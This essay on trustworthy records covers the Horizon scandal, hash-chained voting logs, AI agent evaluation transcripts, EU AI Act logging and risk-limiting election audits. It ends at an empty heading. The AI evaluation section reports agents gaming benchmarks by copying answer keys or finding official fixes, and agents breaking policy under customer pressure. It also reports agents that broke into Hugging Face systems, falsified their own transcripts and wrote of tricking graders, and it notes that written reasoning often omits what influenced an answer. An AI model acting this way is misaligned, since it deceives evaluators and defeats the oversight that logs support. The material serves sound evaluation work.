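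Computer Weekly reports that 555 former subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court in 2018 over Horizon's reliability. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the original version of Horizon was not robust and that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that employees of Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, could change a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Horizon's accounts failed several of the conditions because the software wrote them, people outside the branch could alter them unnoticed, and the subpostmasters could not inspect what lay behind them.

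The law made these weaknesses more dangerous. Before 2000, a party in England and Wales that relied on computer evidence in a criminal case had to show that the computer was working properly, so a sound prosecution could fail on a technicality. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule, a change the Post Office had argued for. The courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary", in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

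A defendant can in principle rebut the presumption, but only with evidence of a fault. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was reliable, while subpostmasters who blamed the system could not establish that it had failed. The Ministry of Justice attributes the injustice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". The two explanations are compatible, because the presumption required defendants to produce evidence of a fault and the failure to disclose prevented them from obtaining it.

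Abolishing the presumption outright would make many simple cases slow and expensive, because nearly all evidence now passes through a computer. Prosecutors would have to prove that every phone and server worked before they could use a text message. The ministry has therefore asked whether the law should distinguish ordinary digital material, such as messages and social media posts, from evidence that software generates. Horizon's shortfalls belong to the second group because no person had observed the missing money.

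The ministry opened its call for evidence in January 2025. The presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when the House of Lords discussed it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Speakers expected the government to act through the rules of criminal procedure, which would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". A new procedure would have to answer her question to prevent another case like Horizon.

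The public inquiry into the Post Office Horizon scandal has continued after most of the appeals arising from the prosecutions ended. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) described it as ongoing, although it had already made recommendations. The Cabinet Office tracks those recommendations on a public dashboard, which it updated in October (*Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026). The government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Post Office had earlier spent more than £100 million fighting the subpostmasters' court case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

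The government has also announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon. One program, Capture, ran in some of them between 1992 and 2000. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* cites a 2024 review by the consultancy Kroll, which found that Capture too was probably faulty. Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office said it had no information about the program, and campaigners had to reconstruct its history from what individuals had kept. An organisation that may use a record to accuse someone should keep it for at least as long as that person can challenge the accusation.

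### Logs that reveal later changes

After a close primary in 2006, officials in Webb County, Texas, found that the final count included some test votes and that someone had cleared several voting machines on election day, possibly erasing real votes. Machines of this kind log events such as when the polls open and when each ballot is cast. But Sandler et al. point out that each machine stored its own log with no protection against changes, so anyone who could tamper with the machine could also edit the log.

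A hash-chained log makes such edits detectable by linking the fingerprints of its entries:

1. The computer writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It writes the second entry and calculates a new hash from that entry and the first hash together.
3. It continues in this way, so each hash depends on every entry so far.
4. It regularly sends the latest hash to people or machines outside its control.

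In symbols, if eₖ is the kth entry and H is the rule for calculating a hash, then

hₖ = H(eₖ, hₖ₋₁).

A toy rule makes the effect visible. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry, and keep the last two digits. Suppose that the entries are the numbers of ballots cast in four successive hours, and someone later changes the second entry from 30 to 20:

| Hour | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | New hash |
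|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 20 | 04 |
| 3 | 25 | 23 | 25 | 53 |
| 4 | 18 | 79 | 18 | 89 |

The change in the second hour alters every later hash. An observer who wrote down 79 when the polls closed can rerun the calculation, get 89, and know that someone has edited the log. Anyone could defeat this toy rule by also changing the third entry to 95, which brings the third hash back to 23. With a real hash function, nobody has a practical way to find such a compensating change.

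The last step in the list is essential because if the only copy of the log and its hashes is on one machine, an attacker can change an entry and recalculate everything after it, producing a new chain that is also consistent. Sandler and his co-authors address this with Auditorium, a system that networks all the voting machines in a polling place. Each machine broadcasts every event to the others with a digital signature, a code that others can check but cannot forge, and all the machines record it. New entries include hashes of earlier entries from other machines, so an attacker would have to take over every machine in the polling place to change the logs without detection.

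Copying the log also protects against accidents. If one machine loses its memory, the others still have its entries. The copies also let investigators see when someone cleared a machine.

A hash chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since someone outside received the hash. If Horizon had recorded one payment twice, a chain would have preserved both entries. In Carteret County, a chain would have contained 3,005 valid entries and none for the next 4,438 voters, because the machine never recorded their votes. The same limit applies to the transcript of an AI run if the harness writes it.

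Someone therefore has to compare each entry with the event it records when the entry is made. VoteBox, the experimental voting system that Sandler and his co-authors built on Auditorium, lets voters and auditors do this during the election. The machine encrypts a vote and sends it to the other machines before the person using it chooses whether to cast the vote or challenge it. If the person challenges it, the machine has to prove what it encrypted, which would expose a machine that had switched the vote. Because the challenge comes after the encryption, no one can program the machine to encrypt votes correctly only when someone is testing it.

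If a machine switches 2% of votes at random, 150 random challenges have about a 95% chance of catching it. The study of printed ballots suggests that few voters would make these challenges without prompting. Auditors can make them instead, as long as the machine cannot distinguish an auditor from an ordinary voter.

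## Reading the logs of an AI evaluation

Item-level results show which tasks an AI agent passed. Transcripts, the logs of its individual runs, show how it passed them and let a reader check whether the grader marked them correctly.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. Suppose that an evaluator tests a customer service agent for an airline:

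1. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, such as the airline's policy, the tools it may use and the limits on the run.
2. During execution, the model writes some reasoning, then replies to the customer or calls a tool, for instance to look up a booking. The tool returns data or an error message, which the model reads before its next step. This loop continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.
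3. The outputs are the final result, here a changed booking, and the grader's verdict on it. The grader may be a program that compares the booking with an answer key, or another AI model with marking instructions.

It can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, because its instructions come from the benchmark, the model's developer and the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and prompts. Graders also make mistakes, so Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader received, its marking rules and its decision.

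Which parts a reader needs depends on what she wants to find out:

| Question | Parts of the transcript needed |
|---|---|
| Did the grader mark the result correctly? | The task instructions, the final result, and the grader's rules and decision |
| Did the agent take a forbidden shortcut? | All the instructions and limits, and every step |
| Why did the agent fail? | The tool calls, the error messages and the reason the run ended |
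| Did the agent do anything dangerous on the way? | Every step, even if the final result was correct |

### What a pass rate leaves untested

Kirgis and colleagues collected cases that contradict each of three conclusions people tend to draw from a high pass rate: that the agent has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, that this ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent is safe to use.

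Some web-browsing agents were asked to answer factual questions by doing research online. They found the benchmark's dataset on a public website and copied the answers, so their scores overstated their research ability. Scores can also be too low. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

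An agent can be capable of solving a problem and still produce work that people would reject. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Many of the rejected solutions fixed the bug but were hard to read or ignored the project's standards.

An agent can also reach a correct result through unsafe steps. In one test, web agents managing online shops and code repositories had to follow a written policy, for example about when to ask the user for confirmation. They broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. Failures also differ in severity, but an agent that makes a typing error and one that deletes a branch of a project both score zero.

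### A procedure in four steps

Reading transcripts without a plan produces anecdotes. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles, which a reader can follow as a procedure.

The evaluator first chooses one question, because it determines which mistakes in her search matter. If she wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, she expects few cases and can check each one by hand, so her search should flag anything suspicious, even if that produces many false alarms. If she wants to know whether agents that write their own tests succeed more often, false alarms and missed cases can both distort the answer.

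She then checks that the log contains the information needed to answer the question. If a transcript omits the rules, for example, she cannot tell from it whether the agent broke them. Kirgis and colleagues report that such omissions often prevent a successful analysis.

The third step is to write a rubric, a set of instructions for deciding whether a transcript contains a given behaviour. The evaluator starts with a broad question, reads some transcripts, and narrows the question into definite conditions. An AI judge can then apply the rubric to thousands of transcripts. To test the judge, the evaluator compares its labels with people's labels on transcripts not used to write the rubric. Precision is the share of the transcripts flagged by the judge that people also flagged, and recall is the share of the transcripts flagged by people that the judge also flagged.

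Kirgis and colleagues recommend drawing this test sample evenly from transcripts with and without the behaviour. That gives people enough cases to label, but the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right) will be lower when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other transcripts. In an evenly divided sample, 90% of its flags are right. If only ten of 1,000 transcripts contain the behaviour, the judge flags nine of them and 99 others, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

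Finally, the evaluator compares the labels with the results. Suppose she finds shortcuts in 40 of 200 runs. Of those, 30 passed (75%), compared with 80 of the other 160 (50%). The reported pass rate is 55%, but it falls to 40% if she counts the runs with shortcuts as failures. If all 40 shortcuts had occurred in failed runs, they would not have inflated the score.

Dividing 75% by 50% gives a risk ratio of 1.5, so runs with a shortcut passed one and a half times as often as runs without one. This doesn't prove that the shortcuts caused the difference, because agents may have found them mainly on easy tasks. Statistical models can allow for differences between tasks and between agents, but Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment. The evaluator could, for example, remove the shortcut and run the same tasks again.

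### The faulty half of τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tried the procedure on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. In it, an AI model plays a customer, and the agent being tested has to talk to the customer, look up and change bookings, and follow the airline's policy. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the benchmark's 50 tasks.

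The benchmark's usual measure rewards consistency. For five attempts it is called pass^5, and it estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and both succeed in 80% of their attempts. One passes eight tasks every time and never passes the other two, so its pass^5 is 80%. The other passes every task four times out of five, so its pass^5 is zero. An airline could have its staff handle the two tasks the first agent fails, but it could not predict which customers the second agent would fail.

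If the agent makes more than five attempts, the measure uses every possible set of five. With n attempts at a task and c successes, the score for that task is

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5),

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from n. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 126/252, or 0.5, because half of the possible sets include the failed attempt. The benchmark score is the average over all the tasks.

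To find faulty tasks, the researchers looked for ones that almost every agent failed, especially those where the more capable agents did worse. They then gave AI judges the policy, the answer key and the transcript of a failed run, and used them to assess whether the agent had made a real mistake or had failed despite following the policy and the customer's wishes. The researchers also checked each task by hand.

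The researchers concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average pass^5 across the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

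The agents' behaviour did not change. On average, they had consistently passed about 10.4 of the 50 tasks, and 10.0 of those were among the 25 sound ones. Removing the faulty tasks therefore halved the denominator but barely changed the numerator.

Removing the hardest tasks from any benchmark raises the scores, so the increase does not itself show that the tasks were faulty. The evidence comes from the fault that the researchers identified in each one. A team at Amazon had also examined the benchmark, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of its work only after finishing their own. The table compares the Amazon team's list and those of the two AI judges with the researchers' list of 25:

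| Checker | Tasks flagged | Also on the researchers' list | On the researchers' list but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |

The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. If the researchers had removed only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged, the average would have been between 33% and 35%. The original score was therefore much too low even on the stricter list, but whether the corrected score is double the original depends on a few disputed tasks. The 40.0% could also be too high, because the judges' rubric covered only failed runs, so they would have missed a fault that let a wrong answer pass.

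A second analysis looked at how easily customers persuaded the agents to break the airline's policy. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbade. An AI judge counted a case only if the agent gave in after the customer had pressed for an exception. It did not count failures such as cancelling the wrong booking by mistake, because the customer had not persuaded the agent to do it.

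Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, yet customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo about four times as often. An airline that compared only the scores could have chosen the model that gives away far more refunds.

Readers can't judge the ratio without the underlying counts. Five attempts at 13 tasks make 65 conversations. If customers had succeeded in four conversations with one agent and one with the other, the difference could easily be chance, whereas 40 against ten would be strong evidence of a real difference. Kirgis and colleagues report how well the AI judges agreed with people about faulty tasks, but not about persuasion.

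### Logs that mislead

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how investigators matched about 1,300 transcripts with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. From these, the investigators worked out who had coordinated the attack, when other agents joined and what reasons they wrote down.

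The investigators had a separate record of the messages, so they could also check how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript step that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

The agents had developed a way to falsify transcripts by making them show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear signs of this. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique but could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts did not meet one of the conditions for a good record, because the agents under suspicion had gained control over part of their contents.

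Even a complete and authentic transcript may not reveal why a model gave an answer, because the model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 models and found that, when a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The reader therefore has to check the agent's actions even if the transcript doesn't mention a shortcut. An explicit admission is more informative. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote about wanting to trick the grader, and the investigators could compare those statements with what the agents did.

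### Objections to reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to read logs because, as tasks become longer, even careful designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent might find. Some critics think evaluators should spend their effort on better benchmarks instead. Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, there would be less need to read how an agent passed if every task were sound and had no shortcuts. But logs also help evaluators improve benchmarks, and the same study used them to find the tasks that needed repair.

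A benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters how the agent succeeds. On SWE-bench, some agents found the official fix in a later version of the project's code, which was still on the computer. They could not do that with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Kirgis and colleagues add that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it. Others argue that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. This is reasonable when a company measures the agent's real work and can see all the consequences.

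A more practical worry is that AI judges need evaluating too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, and they consider it cheaper than running more tests. Their results support a limited role for AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 of the tasks on the Amazon team's list and GPT-5 flagged 22, so both were good at finding suspicious tasks. But deleting every task that GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 that the researchers considered sound. People can check an AI judge's work by reading a sample, so it doesn't need another AI to judge it.

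The Hugging Face investigation shows how difficult it is to read very long logs. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The AI analysts left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR found the AI analysts' work hard to check because they wrote more than a thousand pages, but says people could not have completed the investigation in the six days available without them.

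Developers may also refuse to release logs because they contain test answers, trade secrets or customers' personal data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. But redaction can remove the passage a reader needs. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and the investigators had to paraphrase others. Secrecy is less of an obstacle for public benchmarks, and leaderboards such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench have begun to publish logs with their scores.

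### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically in logs throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works after it goes on sale.

The requirements are most specific for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a database for a face. Its logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

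The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates for the duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

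The EU AI Act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months would have been far too short for the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what. For example, a log may record that a benefits officer approved the system's recommendation to reject a claim, but not whether she knew she was supposed to check the recommendation.

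## Recounting a random sample

Even a complete and honest record can be too long to check entry by entry. Election officials handle this with risk-limiting audits, in which they check a growing random sample of paper ballots by hand. If the sample never gives strong evidence that the announced winner won, they count every ballot, and the hand count replaces the announced result.

### The steps of an audit

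An audit of the kind that Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* runs as follows:

1. Officials confirm that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots since the election.
2. They write a manifest, which lists every batch of ballots, its location and the number of ballots in it. They check that these numbers add up to the total in the election results.
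3. They publish the machines' tallies, or a hash of the file that contains them, and check that the tallies add up to the announced result.
4. They draw a random sample in public.
5. They read the selected ballots by hand while observers watch, and compare them with the machines' results.
6. They stop if the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise they draw more ballots and compare again.

Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" if officials skip the first step, because the sample may then come from a pile of ballots that someone has tampered with.

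Officials have to commit to the tallies before they draw the sample. Suppose ten of a county's 100 batches contain false votes. Someone who could edit the tallies after the draw could correct any false ones in the sample and move the false votes to batches that nobody will check. After its June 2026 runoff, Georgia released the machine tallies for every batch in the state. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026), anyone can calculate the file's hash and compare it with one in a tweet from 25 June, the day the hand count began. A match shows that nobody has changed the tallies since the tweet. The announcement doesn't give the time of the draw, which an observer needs to confirm that the tweet came first.

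The draw usually starts with dice. Homan (2026), in *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, describes 20 people who each rolled a ten-sided die to produce a 20-digit seed. A published program turns the seed into a list of random numbers, and the manifest matches each number to a ballot or batch. In an example from Lindeman and Stark, three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, so number 254 is the 24th ballot in the second batch. The same seed always gives the same list, so any observer can rerun the program and check the selection. When several people roll, one honest participant is enough to keep the others from rigging the sample.

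### What the risk limit means

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the announced winner when a full hand count would find a different one. Officials set it in advance. It applies to the winner, not to the exact tally. With a limit of 5%, an audit of a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count.

The chance that a final result is wrong also depends on how often the machines name the wrong winner, so the 5% limit alone does not determine it. Suppose officials audit 1,000 elections and the machines named the wrong winner in ten of them. On average, at most half of one wrong result would survive the audits. The other 990 results would remain correct, because only a full hand count can change a result. The chance that a given final result is wrong would then be at most one in 2,000. If the machines had been wrong in 500 of the elections,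 an average of up to 25 wrong results would survive, and the chance would be as high as one in 40.

### Ballot polling

In a ballot-polling audit, officials draw individual ballots and note only which candidate each one is for. They need the announced result but no other data from the voting machines.

Suppose the machines reported a 55–45 result and every ballot has a valid vote. The auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for each ballot cast for the announced winner and by 0.9 for each one cast for the loser. These multipliers are twice the reported shares, 0.55 and 0.45. The auditors stop and confirm the result when the score reaches 20.

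To see why this gives a 5% risk limit, suppose the race was really a tie. Each draw is then equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9, which average to 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise she could expect to profit by stopping there. If the announced winner actually lost, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance is even smaller.

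If the reported result is right, 55% of the draws raise the score. The natural logarithm of the score then rises by an average of

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050

per ballot. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 600 ballots. The last ballot usually carries the score slightly past 20, and allowing for this brings the average to about 610. A lucky audit could finish after 32 ballots, if all of them were for the winner, and an unlucky one could take much longer than 610.

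Lindeman and Stark work out the same case at a 10% limit and expect to draw about 480 ballots. The calculation above gives about 470 if the auditors stop at a score of 10 instead of 20. The figures differ mainly because Lindeman and Stark allow for the winner's true share being a point lower than reported. Their auditors also order a full hand count if the score falls below 0.011, so they don't keep drawing ballots indefinitely.

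The number of ballots auditors need to check depends strongly on the margin. For a 50.5–49.5 result, the multipliers are 1.01 and 0.99, and the average is about 60,000 ballots. The size of the electorate hardly matters. Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Barack Obama reportedly received 61% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed his win in the state, at a 10% limit, by checking roughly 97 ballots.

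### Comparing ballots with their records

Auditors need far fewer ballots if the voting system keeps a record of how it read each one. They draw a ballot, find its record and check that the two agree.

Consider a 10-point margin again. A machine that switches one vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two votes, so it must have misread at least 5% of the ballots to produce a false winner. By the rule of three, about 60 ballots without an error rule out an error rate of 5%. Lindeman and Stark's formula is slightly more cautious. At a 10% risk limit and with no errors in the sample, it requires

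n ≥ 4.8 / m

ballots, where m is the margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. Recalculating it for a 5% limit changes 4.8 to about 6.23, so the auditors need 63 ballots at a 10-point margin.

| Reported margin | Ballot polling (average) | Comparison with records (no errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 150 | 32 |
| 10 points | about 610 | 63 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 | about 620 |

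In ballot polling, a ballot for the loser weakens the evidence for the reported result even if it was counted correctly. With a 55–45 split, 45% of the draws do this, and the auditors have to keep drawing until the winner's small lead stands out from chance. In a comparison audit, every ballot the machine recorded correctly supports the result equally, whichever candidate it was for. When the margin is ten times smaller, ballot polling takes about a hundred times as many ballots, while comparison takes only ten times as many.

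Errors that favor the winner increase the required sample. At a 10-point margin, each ballot that the machine counted for the winner but that contains no valid vote adds 14 ballots. Each vote for the loser that the machine counted for the winner adds about 70, because a working machine should almost never make that mistake. At a 1-point margin, these errors add 140 and about 700 ballots. Errors that take votes from the winner reduce the sample, but by less than errors in the winner's favor increase it.

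Comparison audits demand more of the voting system and of the people who store the ballots, because officials have to find the one sheet that matches a particular record, possibly among millions. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) notes that observers may struggle to confirm that officials pulled the right ballot, and suggests printing a serial number on each one. Some places forbid such labels, and records of individual ballots can also endanger ballot secrecy.

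Many states therefore hand-count every ballot in randomly chosen batches and check each total against the machine's. This is simpler to organise but much less efficient. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 random precincts. Ballots from one batch often went through the same scanner with the same settings, so after the first few, the rest add little information.

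Stark (2023) calculates that a batch audit of a presidential election in California would need to examine about 26,700 ballots at a 5% risk limit. His own method, ONEAudit, samples individual ballots even where the voting system reports only precinct totals, and would need about 70. In Georgia's 2022 audit, officials counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark estimates that his method would have required about 1,300.

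### The audits of November 2026

When a race is close, an audit can require a full recount instead of a sample. After the 2020 presidential election in Georgia, the machine count gave a margin of 0.3%. By the formulas above, ballot polling at that margin would require a sample of about 670,000 ballots on average. The Carter Center, which observed the audit, says that finding the sampled ballots would have been more work than counting all of them. Officials therefore hand-counted just over five million ballots in 41,881 batches, according to the *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) by VotingWorks, the nonprofit that supplied the software. The hand count confirmed that Joe Biden had won and changed the margin by 496 votes.

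Georgia carried out a record 20 risk-limiting audits after the elections of 3 November 2026, WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports. A new state law had greatly widened the list of contests to audit and capped the risk limit at 6% for 2026, according to Verified Voting; the state used a limit of 5%.

The fullest account of the outcome comes from a small local outlet. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) summarises a report by VotingWorks, which says officials hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots and confirmed the results. They checked some ballots for more than one contest, making 1,539,171 checks in all, of which 99.98% matched the machine count and about 300 did not. If each mismatch had wrongly moved a vote from the loser to the winner, the overall margin would have been off by about 0.04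 percentage points. But 99.98% is itself an aggregate figure for 20 contests, and a reader would need the breakdown to rule out a cluster of mismatches in one close race.

In Pennsylvania, ten state employees rolled dice to choose batches for an audit of the 2026 governor's race. The Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) told counties to finish the audit by 19 November. WPSU's *Midterms are officially over as Pennsylvania certifies results* (2026) reports that every county had certified its results by 24 November, after two audits, but gives no figures for either audit. In the state's 2024 audit, officials examined more than 37,000 ballots in 55 batches and found six discrepancies (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Post-Election Audits Confirm Accuracy of 2024 General Election*, 2024).

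In the other Pennsylvania audit, each county recounts 2% of its ballots or 2,000 ballots, whichever is fewer. The sample size does not depend on the margin, so the audit has no fixed risk limit. A sample of 2,000 ballots could be far larger than necessary in a landslide and far too small in a close race.

Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit on 18 November, under laws it passed in 2021. The audit covers the US Senate race, in which James Talarico defeated Ken Paxton by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). With a 12-point lead, ballot polling at a 5% risk limit would require about 420 ballots on average. The Houston Public Media article appeared as the audit began, so it doesn't include the result. Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary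 of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026) reports that Texas counties also count a sample of ballots by hand, as they did before the new law.

### Ballot images and paper ballots

Georgia also checks its elections by computer. Its scanners save a picture of every ballot, and a company called Enhanced Voting recounts the votes from these pictures with its own software. For ballots printed by a voting machine, the software reads the printed names instead of the QR code that the scanner counted.

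This review covered about 4.2 million ballots for the November 2026 election and confirmed the outcomes of all 1,155 contests. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports that it found discrepancies in 204 ballot images, only 14 of which showed machine-printed ballots. The article gives the accuracy as 99.999%, but 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots make it about 99.995%. Enhanced Voting's report on the 2025 elections gave 99.999% for machine-printed ballots only, so the 2026 figure may also apply only to those ballots.

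Reading images is faster than counting paper and covers every contest, but it is less independent because the scanner that counts the ballots also makes the images. A program that altered the count could in principle save altered images to match, and both totals would then agree on the wrong winner. Wilson, Musick and colleagues (2025), in *Ballot Image Audit Report*, acknowledge this limit of their own company's method. They write that the voting system does not digitally sign its files, which limits auditors' ability to confirm that the images are genuine and complete. They consider audits of the paper itself essential for software independence.

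An image audit can still catch errors that did not affect the images, such as a QR code that differs from the printed names or a mistake in adding up the votes. One in Hall County in 2025 found a ballot whose text did not match the machine's record of the votes. Wilson and colleagues say officials could settle what the ballot contained only by checking the original. Officials scanned the batch again and certified corrected totals.

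Enhanced Voting reviewed all 18,380 ballot images from a 2026 special election runoff in Georgia and found no discrepancies. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger said in his office's *Audits Confirm 100% Accuracy in Special Election Runoff Outcome* that the state's audits gave voters "100% confirmation that every vote was counted accurately". Neither audit supports so strong a claim, because the hand count covered only a sample of the paper ballots and the image review relied on the scanners. Marilyn Marks, who campaigns for hand-marked ballots, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution after an earlier review that image audits help to locate discrepancies but should not count as "the ground truth".

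Auditors can strengthen an image count by checking a random sample of the images against paper. Merced County, California, did this after a mayoral election in 2011, because its voting system could not report how it had read individual ballots. According to Lindeman and Stark, a doctoral student wrote software to read images of all 7,120 ballots. His count gave the same winner as the official one, with a lead of 192 votes, or 2.7% of the ballots. After the county posted his results online, auditors drew 198 paper ballots at random and compared them with his software's readings. All of them matched, which was enough to confirm his winner, and therefore the official one, at a 10% risk limit.

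In Georgia's 2026 elections, hand audits covered 20 contests and an image audit covered 1,155. Of the two, only the image audit covered the remaining 1,135 or so contests, and its evidence depends on the images faithfully showing the ballots.

### Mistakes in hand counts

People who recount by hand to check a machine make mistakes, but they can catch and correct them. The Georgia Secretary of State cites a 2012 study from Rice and Clemson universities that found error rates of up to 2% in hand counts. In early 2026, election workers in Tarrant County, Texas, hand-counted about 95,000 ballots from a state senate runoff. One of the leaders of the count told KERA News (*Hand-counted audit of Senate runoff election draws scrutiny*, 2026) that the workers found no machine errors but caught and corrected several miscounts of their own.

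Error rates in audits have often been far below 2%. In Pennsylvania's 2023 audit, officials found 24 discrepancies among 201,715 votes. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Post-Election Audit Confirms Accuracy of 2023 Municipal General Election* (2023) attributes such differences mainly to miscounting and unclear marks. Georgia's change of 496 votes in five million is also small, but it is a net figure, so a larger number of mistakes may have cancelled out.

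Sampling makes hand counting more manageable, because it is much easier for two people to agree on how to read one ballot than for a team to sort thousands. Auditors' mistakes also tend to cause extra work more often than false confirmations. If an auditor misreads a ballot that the machine read correctly, the mismatch makes the sample larger. She would hide a machine's error only by making the same error. This is more likely if she already knows how the machine read the ballot, so she should read it before she sees the machine's record.

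Human error is a serious problem when the margin is tiny. Lancaster County held a recount after a Pennsylvania House race there ended with a lead of 30 votes out of 28,560. An error rate of 2% would affect about 570 ballots. Wilson and colleagues doubt that a hand count is precise enough to settle a difference of one vote. In such cases, officials may need to count more than once and resolve each disputed ballot individually.

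In November 2026, the winners of three statewide races in Kansas led by between 5,600 and 11,100 votes out of about 1.1 million. HPPR's *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* (2026) reports that audits changed the totals by fewer than 100 votes in the three races combined. The state's elections director said the differences came from voters who had circled a name or only partly filled in an oval, which a person can interpret but a scanner may not.

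A recount cannot correct errors in the records being counted, such as a ballot on which a machine printed the wrong name. The risk limit covers every kind of error in counting the ballots, but it is valid only if the ballots are right.

### Regrading a benchmark

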